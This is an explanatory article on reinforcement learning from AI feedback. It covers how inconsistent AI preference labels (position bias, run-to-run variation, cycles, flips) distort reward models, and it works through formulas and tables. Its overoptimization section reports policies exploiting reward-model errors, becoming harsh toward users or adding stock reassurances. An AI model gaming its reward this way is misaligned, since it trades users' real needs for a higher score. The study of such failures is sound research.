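# How inconsistent AI preference labels affect reward models and the policies trained on them

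## How AI preference labels become a reward model and a policy

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on comparisons made by another language model. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Both methods first use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores individual responses. The language model being trained, called the policy, then learns to write responses that score well.

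Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained summarizers this way on human comparisons. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had people judge which response was more helpful and a language model judge which was less harmful. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the two kinds of feedback. On summarization, human evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to its starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

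### One pair, from prompt to policy update

One of the prompts that Bai and colleagues use as an example asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi. Suppose the policy, before any reinforcement learning, writes two responses. Response A recommends an app for the purpose. Response B explains that hacking into the network would invade the neighbor's privacy, and advises against it. (In the paper, B is a revision of A, but the two would make an ordinary comparison pair.)

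The AI labeler is the language model that decides which of two responses is better. Its prompt contains the conversation, a written principle, the two responses, labeled A and B, and the opening words of an answer for it to complete. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 such principles and drew one at random for each comparison. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". Some principles' only criterion is which response is less harmful, while others also count against preachy or overly reactive responses, so two draws could yield different verdicts on the same pair of refusals.

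A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the labeler doesn't need to write out a verdict. The software takes the probabilities of "A" and "B" and rescales them to add up to one. If the result is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, the training set gains one entry with the prompt, B as the preferred response and A as the rejected one. A builder can also keep the 0.9 as a soft label.

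The reward model is usually a copy of a language model with a new last layer that outputs one number. Early in training, it might score A at 0.4 and B at 0.1, even though B was labeled the better response. Training on the entry raises B's score and lowers A's, and after many thousands of entries the scores might be 0.3 for A and 1.3 for B. The trained model can also score responses that no labeler has compared, which is the reason for training it.

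In the last step, the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. After enough updates, the policy rarely recommends the hacking app. The labeler plays no part in this step. As Lee and colleagues point out, the reward model learned from responses that the *initial* policy wrote, so it becomes stale as the policy's responses grow less like those. If its scores are wrong for some new kind of response, nothing corrects them unless someone collects new labels.

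### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring one response depend only on the margin, the difference between the two scores:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In the wifi example the margin is 1.3 − 0.3 = 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts a preference for B in 73% of comparisons. Adding 10 to both scores would not change this prediction, so comparisons can identify differences between scores but not their absolute level (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

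Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is small when the reward model scores the labeled winner much higher than the labeled loser, and large when it scores the loser much higher.

| Margin between the two scores | Predicted preference for the higher-scored response | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if the label points the other way |
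|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

The two loss columns differ by exactly the margin, so a wrong label adds nothing to the loss when the two scores are tied and a lot when they are far apart.

The Bradley-Terry model also allows for disagreement between labels. At a true margin of 1, it predicts that 27% of labels will favor the lower-scored response. Contradictory labels are therefore not evidence by themselves that the model is wrong, and how labels split on similar pairs helps estimate the margin.

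### Three ways to put the preferences to work

Best-of-n is the simplest way to optimize against a reward model. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change, but the responses that reach the user now come from a different distribution. KL divergence measures how far that distribution is from the original one. For best-of-n, it depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.8 for 16 responses and 5.9 for 1,000, so moving the distribution further soon takes a lot of compute.

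Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights instead. The policy writes a response, and the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of that response according to its reward. If the reward were the score alone, the policy could drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Builders therefore subtract a KL penalty, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already did:

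reward = r(response) − β · log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

With β at 0.1, a response that has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3 points. Stiennon and colleagues include this penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. The exact solution to the penalized objective multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. A small β therefore magnifies mistakes in the scores. At β = 0.1, overrating a response by half a point multiplies its odds against a correctly scored response by e^5, or about 148.

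Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) started from the same exact solution and solved it for the scores. Any policy therefore implies a set of scores, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio in the penalty above, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, where only the margin matters. Substituting the implied scores into the cross-entropy loss gives a loss on the policy itself. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the push is stronger when the implied scores rank the rejected response higher. The label alone determines which response becomes more likely, so a wrong label directly affects the policy's weights.

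### Overoptimization and the gold reward

A reward model imperfectly approximates what people want. Overoptimization is the stage at which its score still rises while the true quality of the responses stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for the regime in which true reward strictly declines. Bai and colleagues observed overoptimization in their own policies, which, after too much training, became overly harsh toward users who asked harmful questions, or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to hostile prompts.

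The effect is hard to measure because tracking true quality through a training run takes a great many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, the gold reward, as the truth. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90% of them to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against a proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting responses with the gold model as well. Neither the proxy nor the policy had access to those gold scores, which show how much of the apparent progress is real at every point.

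As the proxy score kept climbing, the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning. Here α is the initial gain and β is the rate at which it erodes (this β is unrelated to the penalty). The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and still held up to 60,000. The gain eroded more slowly with larger proxies. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, so the problem persists even without a separate reward model.

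The labels in this experiment contained no errors, because the gold model always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, however small the difference. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier, so they kept the fixed rule. A limited number of comparisons, a limited network and responses unlike those in the training set are therefore enough to produce overoptimization, even without wrong labels. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) considered clean labels unrealistic because human annotators typically agree only 60 to 75% of the time, so they added a version of the experiment with 25% of the labels reversed.

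Gao and colleagues also considered a proxy score equal to the gold score plus independent noise, with both the gold score and the noise normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then raises the gold score, on average, by a fixed fraction of a point, equal to the variance of the gold score divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, the fraction is one half. Selecting on such a proxy is inefficient, but it doesn't lower the gold score on average. Since the gold score did fall, there must have been some other error. They expect the main cause to be responses outside the range of the training data. For instance, a proxy trained on comparisons in which longer answers won may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

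Because the gold model defines the truth in this design, the experiment measures the gap between the labels and the reward model but not any gap between the labels and what people want. This matters for AI feedback because an AI labeler can make the same mistake consistently. A reward model could then reproduce its labels perfectly and still train the policy toward the wrong behavior.

### When the labeler contradicts itself

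If the two responses in the wifi pair are swapped, the refusal comes first, and a labeler that chose it before should now answer "A". If the labeler answers "B" both times, it has chosen a different response each time because of the order. Lee and colleagues ran this test on pairs of summaries with three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model. The largest chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest in 56%. When a labeler chooses by position, showing the pair only once, in random order, gives the right label half the time.

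Recent models still give inconsistent preference labels. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on responses that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Even the most stable models reversed about a quarter of their verdicts when the order of the responses changed. Those pairs are unusually similar, but pairs in a real pipeline can be similar too, because both responses often come from the same policy. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a hard test set with six answers from a single model to each question. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to hold a consistent preference in nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

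A flip is a label opposite to the preference it is meant to record, and the flip rate, ε, is the share of all labels that are flips. How much harm a given flip rate does depends on which pairs are flipped. Uniform flips are equally likely on every pair, whatever the responses contain. Concentrated flips are more likely on some pairs, such as near ties or pairs where presentation order decides the label. A systematic error differs from both because the labeler gives the same wrong verdict whenever it sees a certain kind of response, so it may never contradict itself.

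*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) makes a good case that many contradictions are harmless. Under the Bradley-Terry model, verdicts on pairs close in quality should vary, and this variation averages out over many comparisons. Reversals on pairs far apart in quality are real errors and tend to push a score in one direction. In the paper's simulation, every artificial judge agreed with human verdicts on exactly 60% of pairs, yet the rankings got worse as the disagreements moved from close pairs to distant ones.

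Other results make it risky to count on averaging. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models what a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Repeating the questions reduced the variation from call to call, but a persistent discrepancy between differently worded questions remained. The size of that discrepancy does not carry over to preference labels, because the study measured prices rather than choices between responses. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) bears more directly on the Bradley-Terry assumption. It found that models' choices formed more cycles (A over B, B over C and C over A) than random noise around a single ranking could explain, even with the prompt and the order held fixed. Anyone who trains on such labels needs to know whether the contradictions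 cancel out or leave errors in the reward model's scores that a policy will exploit.

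## Finding out what kind of inconsistency the labels contain, and how much

A noise model is an assumption about how likely each label is to be wrong. Builders need one to predict what the reward model will learn and to decide how much data to collect. The easiest way to gather evidence for one is to ask the labeler about the same pairs again, which takes extra calls but no human judgments. But contradictions reveal only some errors, and very different sets of labels can contain the same number of contradictions.

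### From disagreement to a flip rate

Suppose that every label has the same probability ε of being a flip, and that flips occur independently. Two labels on the same pair then disagree when exactly one of them is a flip. That can happen in two ways, each with probability ε(1 − ε), so

probability of disagreement = 2ε(1 − ε)

If the labels disagree on 18% of pairs, the flip rate is 10%, because 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. For any disagreement rate d, the flip rate is

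ε = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

A flip rate of 90% would also produce 18% disagreement, so estimating the flip rate with this formula requires assuming that the labeler is right more often than wrong. Disagreement peaks at 50%, when every label is a coin toss. A sample of 1,000 pairs is enough for a rough estimate. At that size, an observed 18% has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, which puts the flip rate between 8.5% and 11.5%.

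Real pairs are rarely all equally likely to be mislabeled. If p is the probability of a wrong label on a particular pair, the expected disagreement is the average of 2p(1 − p) over all pairs. The value of p is the same for every pair if flips are uniform, higher for some pairs than others if flips are concentrated, and close to one for pairs where the labeler makes a systematic error.

| Kind of error | Where the wrong labels fall | Wrong labels | Disagreement between two labels |
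|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips | 10% chance on every pair | 10% | 18% |
| Concentrated flips | 50% chance on a fifth of the pairs, none elsewhere | 10% | 10% |
| Systematic error | Always wrong on a tenth of the pairs | 10% | 0% |

At a given average flip rate, labels disagree less often the more p varies between pairs (the reduction is twice the variance of p), so the formula gives a minimum for the average flip rate. When labels disagree on 18% of pairs, that rate is 10% if every pair is equally likely to be flipped, but 18% if all the flips fall on pairs where the labeler is in effect choosing at random.

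Flips are likely to concentrate on pairs whose responses are nearly tied. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used a gold reward model to simulate two kinds of labeler. One flips every label with a fixed probability. The other prefers the better response with probability σ(margin/γ), where the margin is the difference between the two responses' gold rewards, so it makes more mistakes when the margin is small or γ is large. On summaries, γ = 0.9 gives an average flip rate of 20%, but a pair with a margin of 0.5 has a 36% chance of a flip and a pair with a margin of 3 has a 3% chance. With uniform flips at the same average rate, both pairs would have a 20% chance. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, call the uneven kind of noise instance-dependent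 and consider it typical of preference data because complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes systematic errors as predictable, structured departures from the intended criteria, such as a labeler's preference for longer responses regardless of quality.

### Swapping the two responses

Lee and colleagues ran the swap test on three PaLM 2 models and found contradictions in 18% of pairs for the large model, rising to 56% for the extra-small one. Flips unrelated to response order cannot explain the 56%, because they cause at most 50% disagreement. Sampling error cannot explain the excess either, because it would be only about two points in a test of 3,000 to 4,000 pairs.

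The large model chose the first summary in 94% of its contradictions, while the smaller models chose the second in 91% and 99% of theirs. Uniform flips would split contradictions evenly between the two positions, so they don't explain this pattern, even though a 10% flip rate would produce the large model's 18% contradiction rate. If chance reversals do split evenly, doubling the number of contradictions that favor the less common position gives a rough estimate of how many were due to chance, and the rest are due to the order of the summaries.

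| Labeler | Same position both times | Usual choice in those pairs | Estimated share due to order | Estimated share due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 18% | First | 16% | 2% |
| PaLM 2 S | 21% | Second | 17% | 4% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 56% | Second | 55% | 1% |

The small chance component makes sense, because the models always wrote their most probable next word.

Suppose a builder labels 100,000 pairs once each, with the two responses in random order, using a labeler that decides 18% of pairs by position and gets the others right. About half of the 18,000 labels decided by position will be wrong, which makes 9,000 errors, or 9% of the dataset. Uniform flips at a rate of 10% would cause a similar number of errors, 10,000, but they would fall on clear-cut pairs as often as on close ones. The position-driven labeler produces 82,000 reliable labels and 18,000 that contain no information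 about quality, so a reward model will learn different margins from the two datasets.

This result depends on the order being random. If the software always put one model's responses first, a labeler that favors the first position would favor that model on every pair decided by order, and the flips would become a systematic error. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that the standard loading software for RewardBench, a test set of preference pairs, uses a fixed order, with every preferred response first.

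Norman and colleagues also ran the swap test on 17 newer models, with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. On average, swapping the answers changed the verdict on 10% of pairs from MT-Bench, a set of general conversations, and on 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. JudgeBench rates ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 38% for GPT-4o-mini. Counting how often a labeler answers "A" can miss this inconsistency. On MT-Bench, GPT-5.4-mini chose the first position 50% of the time, to within about a percentage point, yet swapping changed 14% of its verdicts.

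### Repeating the same prompt

The swap test runs the labeler a second time, so it also picks up run-to-run variation. Repeating the prompt unchanged isolates that variation. A labeler can look consistent when the prompt is repeated but inconsistent when the responses are swapped. On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B's individual verdicts matched the majority of its own runs 99% of the time, but swapping the responses changed 37% of its verdicts.

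Setting a model's temperature to zero makes it choose the most probable next word, but hosted models' outputs still vary between runs, probably because rounding errors depend on how the provider groups requests. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times at temperature zero on 5,000 comparisons from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of user prompts. On average, two runs disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons, including cases where only one run called a tie.

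These results are detailed enough to test the uniform model. If each verdict had only two possible outcomes, 4.9% disagreement would imply a uniform flip rate of 2.5%. About 23% of comparisons would then change at least once in ten runs, and in nearly 90% of those, a single run would differ from the other nine. Ayyagari found that only 12.5% of comparisons changed, and that a single run differed in 26% of those. In the rest, the runs split more evenly, so the instability comes from a small group of comparisons on which the labeler is close to undecided.

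The amount of instability also varies widely between labelers. On the same benchmark, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of comparisons and two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on 5.2%, so a published figure for one model is a poor guide to how unstable another will be.

### Stable averages, unstable labels

A labeler can rank models consistently while giving inconsistent labels. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' fixed responses to 500 Arena-Hard prompts. The labeler saw each pair in both orders, and Yorke combined the two verdicts into a win, a loss or a tie. Three identical runs in October 2026 gave one of the models overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. But an average of 21.2% of prompts changed outcome between two such runs.

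The average barely moved because the changes nearly canceled out. Of the 105 prompts whose labels changed between the first two runs, 56 moved toward one model and 49 toward the other. A stable average is good enough for comparing two models, but a reward model trains on the individual labels, including those that changed.

The changes were again concentrated near ties. Yorke measured each prompt's margin in a separate run and found that 43% of prompts with a margin of zero changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% at the largest margins. The two models were deliberately well matched, so the overall rate is probably higher than it would be for less evenly matched models.

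The 21.2% can give different flip rates for the same labeler, depending on how the builder handles ties. Only 2.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other, while the other 19.2% moved into or out of a tie. Since 18.5% of prompts tied in a typical run, about 9% must have tied in both runs. If the builder drops every prompt that tied in either run, 2.8% of the remaining prompts disagree, and the formula gives a flip rate of 1.4%. If the builder settles each tie with a coin toss instead, about 16% of prompts disagree, and the flip rate is about 9%.

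The wording of the prompt also affects the labels. When Yorke asked for a verdict without any reasoning and cut several other instructions, only 5.6% of outcomes changed on a rerun. But 41.6% differed from the outcomes under the original prompt, mainly because the labeler declared many more ties. The study had no correct answers to compare the labels with, so we can't tell whether the more repeatable prompt gave better ones.

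A smaller change, which told the labeler to put accuracy first, altered 26.9% of outcomes, 6.7 points more than the average for unchanged reruns of the two prompts. Subtracting the rerun average would also help with a pipeline like Constitutional AI's, which draws a principle at random for each comparison, because it separates the contradictions that come from changing the principle from those that would have occurred anyway.

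### Preference cycles

Builders can also find contradictions without asking about any pair twice, by looking for cycles, in which a labeler prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, had labelers compare all six pairs among four responses to each prompt. Cycles appeared in 5 to 9% of these evaluations, including 5.0% with GPT-5.2 as the labeler and 8.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

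If every label is equally likely to be flipped, we can estimate the flip rate from the share of prompts whose labels contain a cycle. Suppose the true ranking runs from response 1, the best, to response 4. Flipping only the label between two neighbors, such as 2 and 3, swaps them in the ranking, but flipping only the label between two responses further apart, such as 1 and 3, creates a cycle. Three of the six pairs are not neighbors, so when flips are rare, the share of prompts with a cycle is about three times the flip rate. The exact calculation gives flip rates of 1.7% for GPT-5.2 and 2.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

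These estimates are probably too low. Flips on near ties mostly affect responses that are next to each other in the ranking, where a single flip creates no cycle, and the method ignores pairs that the labeler calls a tie. Systematic errors can also create no cycles, since a labeler that always picks the longer response ranks the responses consistently. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* gives evidence that some models produce more cycles than chance allows, which makes it doubtful that cycles are generally a sign of random error, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues mainly treat them. A cycle rate is more useful for comparing labelers or prompts than for setting ε.

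### Why disagreement with people is not a flip rate

Papers often report how many AI labels differ from human ones and call the result noise. Gao, Alon and Metzler collected such figures and summarized the noise in preference data as 20 to 40%. For AI labelers, the figures range from 15% on some MT-Bench comparisons to about 41% on a Meta dataset. These numbers combine the labeler's random flips, its systematic errors and the mistakes of the people it is compared with. They also list noise of 19 to 37% in crowd workers' own labels on MT-Bench.

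A calculation shows how much the human share can matter. If people flip labels at a rate h, independently of the labeler, then

disagreement with people = ε(1 − h) + h(1 − ε)

The best labeler in Lee and colleagues' summarization test disagreed with human labels on 22% of pairs. Human annotators agree with one another on 73 to 77% of pairs in that dataset. If random flips explain all of the human disagreement, the human error rate h is about 15% and the labeler's is about 10%. The labeler's true error rate is probably higher, because the test kept only pairs that annotators had labeled confidently, where h should be lower. The estimate also assumes that people and the labeler make errors independently, which may not hold. If confident wording misleads both, they will agree on the wrong response and the comparison will miss the error.

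Even a perfect correction for human mistakes would not separate a labeler's random errors from its systematic ones. A labeler that flips 10% of its labels at random disagrees with a perfect reference as often as one that always misjudges the same 10% of pairs. Labeling each pair several times and averaging the results reduces only the random errors.

Automatic noise detectors have a similar problem. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, software that looks for labels at odds with a trained classifier's predictions. It flagged 6% of the AI labels in UltraFeedback, but 39% of the human labels in HH-RLHF and 48% of those in SHP. If 48% of SHP's labels were random flips, no reward model could agree with more than 52% of the dataset's labels. Yet Gao, Alon and Metzler list one that agrees with 74%. Many of the flagged labels must therefore have been hard for Cleanlab's classifier to predict rather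 than randomly flipped.

To look for systematic errors, a builder can have careful human annotators check pairs on which the labeler gave the same verdict in both orders and on repeated runs. If every label has the same 10% chance of being flipped at random, two matching labels are both wrong only 1.2% of the time, so a much higher error rate among matching labels points to a systematic error. Testing for specific biases is also worthwhile, because they change between generations of models. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between response length and verdict in any of their 21 models, at least with the one prompt they used.

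A second labeler from another developer can reveal errors that the first one makes consistently. In all ten of Ayyagari's runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked its own answers above those of Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, while all three Claude models ranked Qwen3-235B higher. Gemini may have favored its own writing, or the labelers may have differed in how they treated answers cut off by a length limit. The results are consistent with either explanation.

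## Predicting what the reward model learns from flipped labels

With enough labels, chance errors fade. If 68% of all the labels that a labeler could give on some kind of pair favor one response, a large dataset will contain close to 68%, and a flexible reward model will learn to predict that share. The error that remains is bias, which more labels of the same kind do not reduce. To see the bias on its own, suppose that labels are unlimited and that the reward model can give every response any score. (A real dataset is finite, so chance errors come on top.)

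### How uniform flips shrink a margin

Let p be the probability that an unflipped label favors response B over response A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, p is σ(true margin), and flips come on top of the variation that this already allows for. A recorded label favors B either because the unflipped label did and no flip occurred, or because the unflipped label favored A and a flip reversed it. Adding the two probabilities gives the share of recorded labels that favor B:

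q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

The reward model learns from q and has no access to p. If it gives the pair a margin of m, its average loss is −q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m). The slope of this loss is σ(m) − q, so the loss is smallest when σ(m) = q, which means

learned margin = ln(q / (1 − q))

In the wifi example, the true margin is 1 and p is 73%. With 10% of labels flipped, q is 68% and the learned margin is 0.78. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses the same formula for q and notes that the change in log-odds biases the learned preferences.

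| True margin | Learned at ε = 10% | Learned at ε = 25% | Learned at ε = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.05 | 0.39 |
| No limit | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.41 |

Flipped labels multiply small margins by about 1 − 2ε and shrink large ones proportionally more, because the learned margin has an upper limit. However much better B is, a share ε of the labels will still favor A, so q cannot exceed 1 − ε and the learned margin cannot exceed ln((1 − ε)/ε). At a flip rate of 10%, a true margin of 4.6 becomes 2.11 and a true margin of 10 becomes 2.20. The reward model therefore gives a good response and an excellent one nearly the same reward if both have only been compared with a very bad one.

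Researchers allowed for such errors before anyone trained language models this way. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared short video clips of behavior, and the training method assumed that 10% of their answers were random. Random answers are wrong half the time, which gives a flip rate of 5% and a ceiling of 2.94. The stated reason was that people make some mistakes however large the difference is. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tried the same adjustment but estimated the share of random answers from the data. Both methods build the ceiling into the assumed curve, so the rewards need not shrink to fit the flipped labels. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training makes no such allowance, so the flips shrink the rewards it learns.

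The link function converts a margin into a preference probability. Uniform flips at rate ε change it from the logistic function to a curve that levels off at ε and 1 − ε. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, warns that training with the wrong link can bias the inferred rewards and misalign the policy. A builder who knows ε can still recover the original probability p from the flipped probability q as (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). Kallus also shows that it is possible to learn the best policy without knowing the link, provided that the policy class contains that policy and that prompts have at least three responses with sufficiently varied margins.

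Many AI labelers always output their most probable verdict, so p can be 0 or 1 for every pair. Training on unlimited clean labels would then increase every margin without limit. With flips, each pair's learned margin equals the ceiling, however close the two responses are in quality. A reward model can still learn graded scores from such labels by treating similar responses alike, but the labels for a single pair contain no information about the size of its margin.

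### Three responses, compared equally often

Suppose three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and 25% of labels are flipped. The flips shrink the margin from 1 to 0.47 for each neighboring pair and from 2 to 0.80 for the outer pair. But if each neighboring margin is 0.47, the outer margin has to be 0.94, so no three scores can produce all three learned margins.

The conflict arises because a large margin shrinks by more than the combined shrinkage of two smaller margins that add up to it. The smaller margins would always still add up to the large one only if the transformation multiplied every margin by the same number, and a curve with a ceiling cannot do that.

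The reward model therefore has to compromise. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved what the compromise is. Apart from a constant, the training loss measures the mismatch between the predicted and actual label shares, as a KL divergence, averaged over pairs according to how often each pair appears in the data. If all three pairs are equally common, symmetry puts the scores at s, 0 and −s. The loss is smallest when the top response's predicted win rate equals its actual one:

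σ(s) + σ(2s) = 0.616 + 0.690

This gives s = 0.43, so the reward model ranks the responses in the right order but puts neighboring ones 0.43 apart instead of 1. The misfit would be easy to miss because the model's predictions are close to the label rates. It predicts 60.5% for neighboring pairs, compared with 61.6% in the labels, and 70.1% for the outer pair, compared with 69.0%.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when every pair is equally common and data are unlimited, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their average win rate against the others, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. Flipping labels uniformly at rate ε turns an average win rate w into ε + (1 − 2ε)w. As long as ε is below 50%, a higher w still gives a higher result, so the ranking stays the same.

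Uniform flips also leave the order intact when some responses appear more often than others, if one policy writes both responses in each pair independently, as is common. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proved in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the fitted scores then reproduce each response's average win rate against that policy's output, so the argument about w applies again.

Both theorems assume that labelers see each response in many comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that each response usually appears in only one. The reward model therefore has to infer scores from what similar responses have in common. Average win rates then describe kinds of responses rather than individual ones, and some kinds may be compared with stronger responses than others.

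Pukdee and colleagues also tested what happens when labels don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. They altered a set of synthetic preferences so that no scores could reproduce them, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the error in the learned scores fell by more than two thirds. But the average error in predicted preferences fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall from 6.9 to 2.8 for unaltered preferences. Uniform flips also change the best-fitting scores, so this experiment isolates only the part of the error that comes from preferences no scores can match.

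### Uneven comparisons can reverse the order

Flipped labels are more likely to change the order of the responses when some are compared against different responses than others are. For example, suppose the true rewards are 3.1 for A, 3.0 for B, 1.5 for D and 0 for C, and the flip rate is 10%. The labeler compares A only with C, B only with D, and D also with C.

| Pair | True margin | Learned margin |
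|---|---|---|
| A over C | 3.1 | 1.86 |
| B over D | 1.5 | 1.12 |
| D over C | 1.5 | 1.12 |

These three comparisons don't form a loop, so the reward model can match every learned margin exactly. If C scores 0, then A scores 1.86, D scores 1.12, and B scores 2.24, which is 1.12 more than D. The reward model ranks B well above A, although A is slightly better.

A's score comes from one large margin over C, while B's is the sum of two smaller margins, which the flips shrank less. A's learned margin over C cannot exceed 2.20, so A would score below B even if A's true reward were 100.

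Without flips, the same comparisons would not distort the scores, and A would score 3.1 and B 3.0. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) proved in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* that when labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted scores converge to the true ones under a wide range of fixed comparison patterns, including uneven ones.

Comparing A and B directly helps only if there are enough such comparisons. With 10% of labels flipped, 52% of the labels on that pair favor A. If the pair is half as common as the other three, the other three together outweigh it and B still scores higher. If it is equally common, A finishes ahead by less than 0.003 points. If the labeler compares all six possible pairs equally often, the order is right again, with scores of 2.04 for A, 1.97 for B, 0.94 for D and 0 for C.

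Munos and colleagues proved the general point behind this example. If no set of scores can reproduce the preferences exactly, the fitted scores depend on which responses the policy tends to write, because that determines which pairs end up in the data. For the responses with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, with the same labeler and a flip rate of 25% throughout, the learned gap between the best two is 0.43 when all pairs are equally common. It is 0.47 if the dataset leaves out the pair of best and worst, and 0.33 if it compares the best two only with the worst.

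Very strong preferences make this worse. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) examines how a Bradley-Terry model predicts the preference between two responses it has not seen compared, based on how often each beats a third response. If the first beats the third 99.99% of the time and the third beats the second 2% of the time, the model predicts that the first beats the second 99.5% of the time. If the 99.99% were 98.01%, the prediction would drop to 50%.

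Even rare flips can cause a change that large when the reward model has to infer a comparison through a near-certain one. With 2% of labels flipped, the 99.99% becomes 98.0% and the 2% becomes 3.9%, so the model predicts 67% for the unseen pair. Labeling that pair directly, with the same flip rate, would have given 98%.

Uneven comparisons can easily arise in practice. If a builder pairs a strong model's responses with a much weaker model's, the strong responses are in A's position. If the builder labels new data after every round of training and compares each policy only with the one before, the later responses are in B's position, several short steps from the start. A reward model trained on both datasets could then overrate the later policies. Pukdee and colleagues point to another warning sign, a preferred response made by editing the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry model is guaranteed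 to hold if the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently, and an edited pair violates that condition.

### What agreement with noisy labels guarantees

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, which they call order consistency, and doesn't need accurate margins. This is correct for best-of-n, because any transformation that preserves the order leaves the same response with the highest score. But reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the scores, so shrunken rewards change how far the policy moves.

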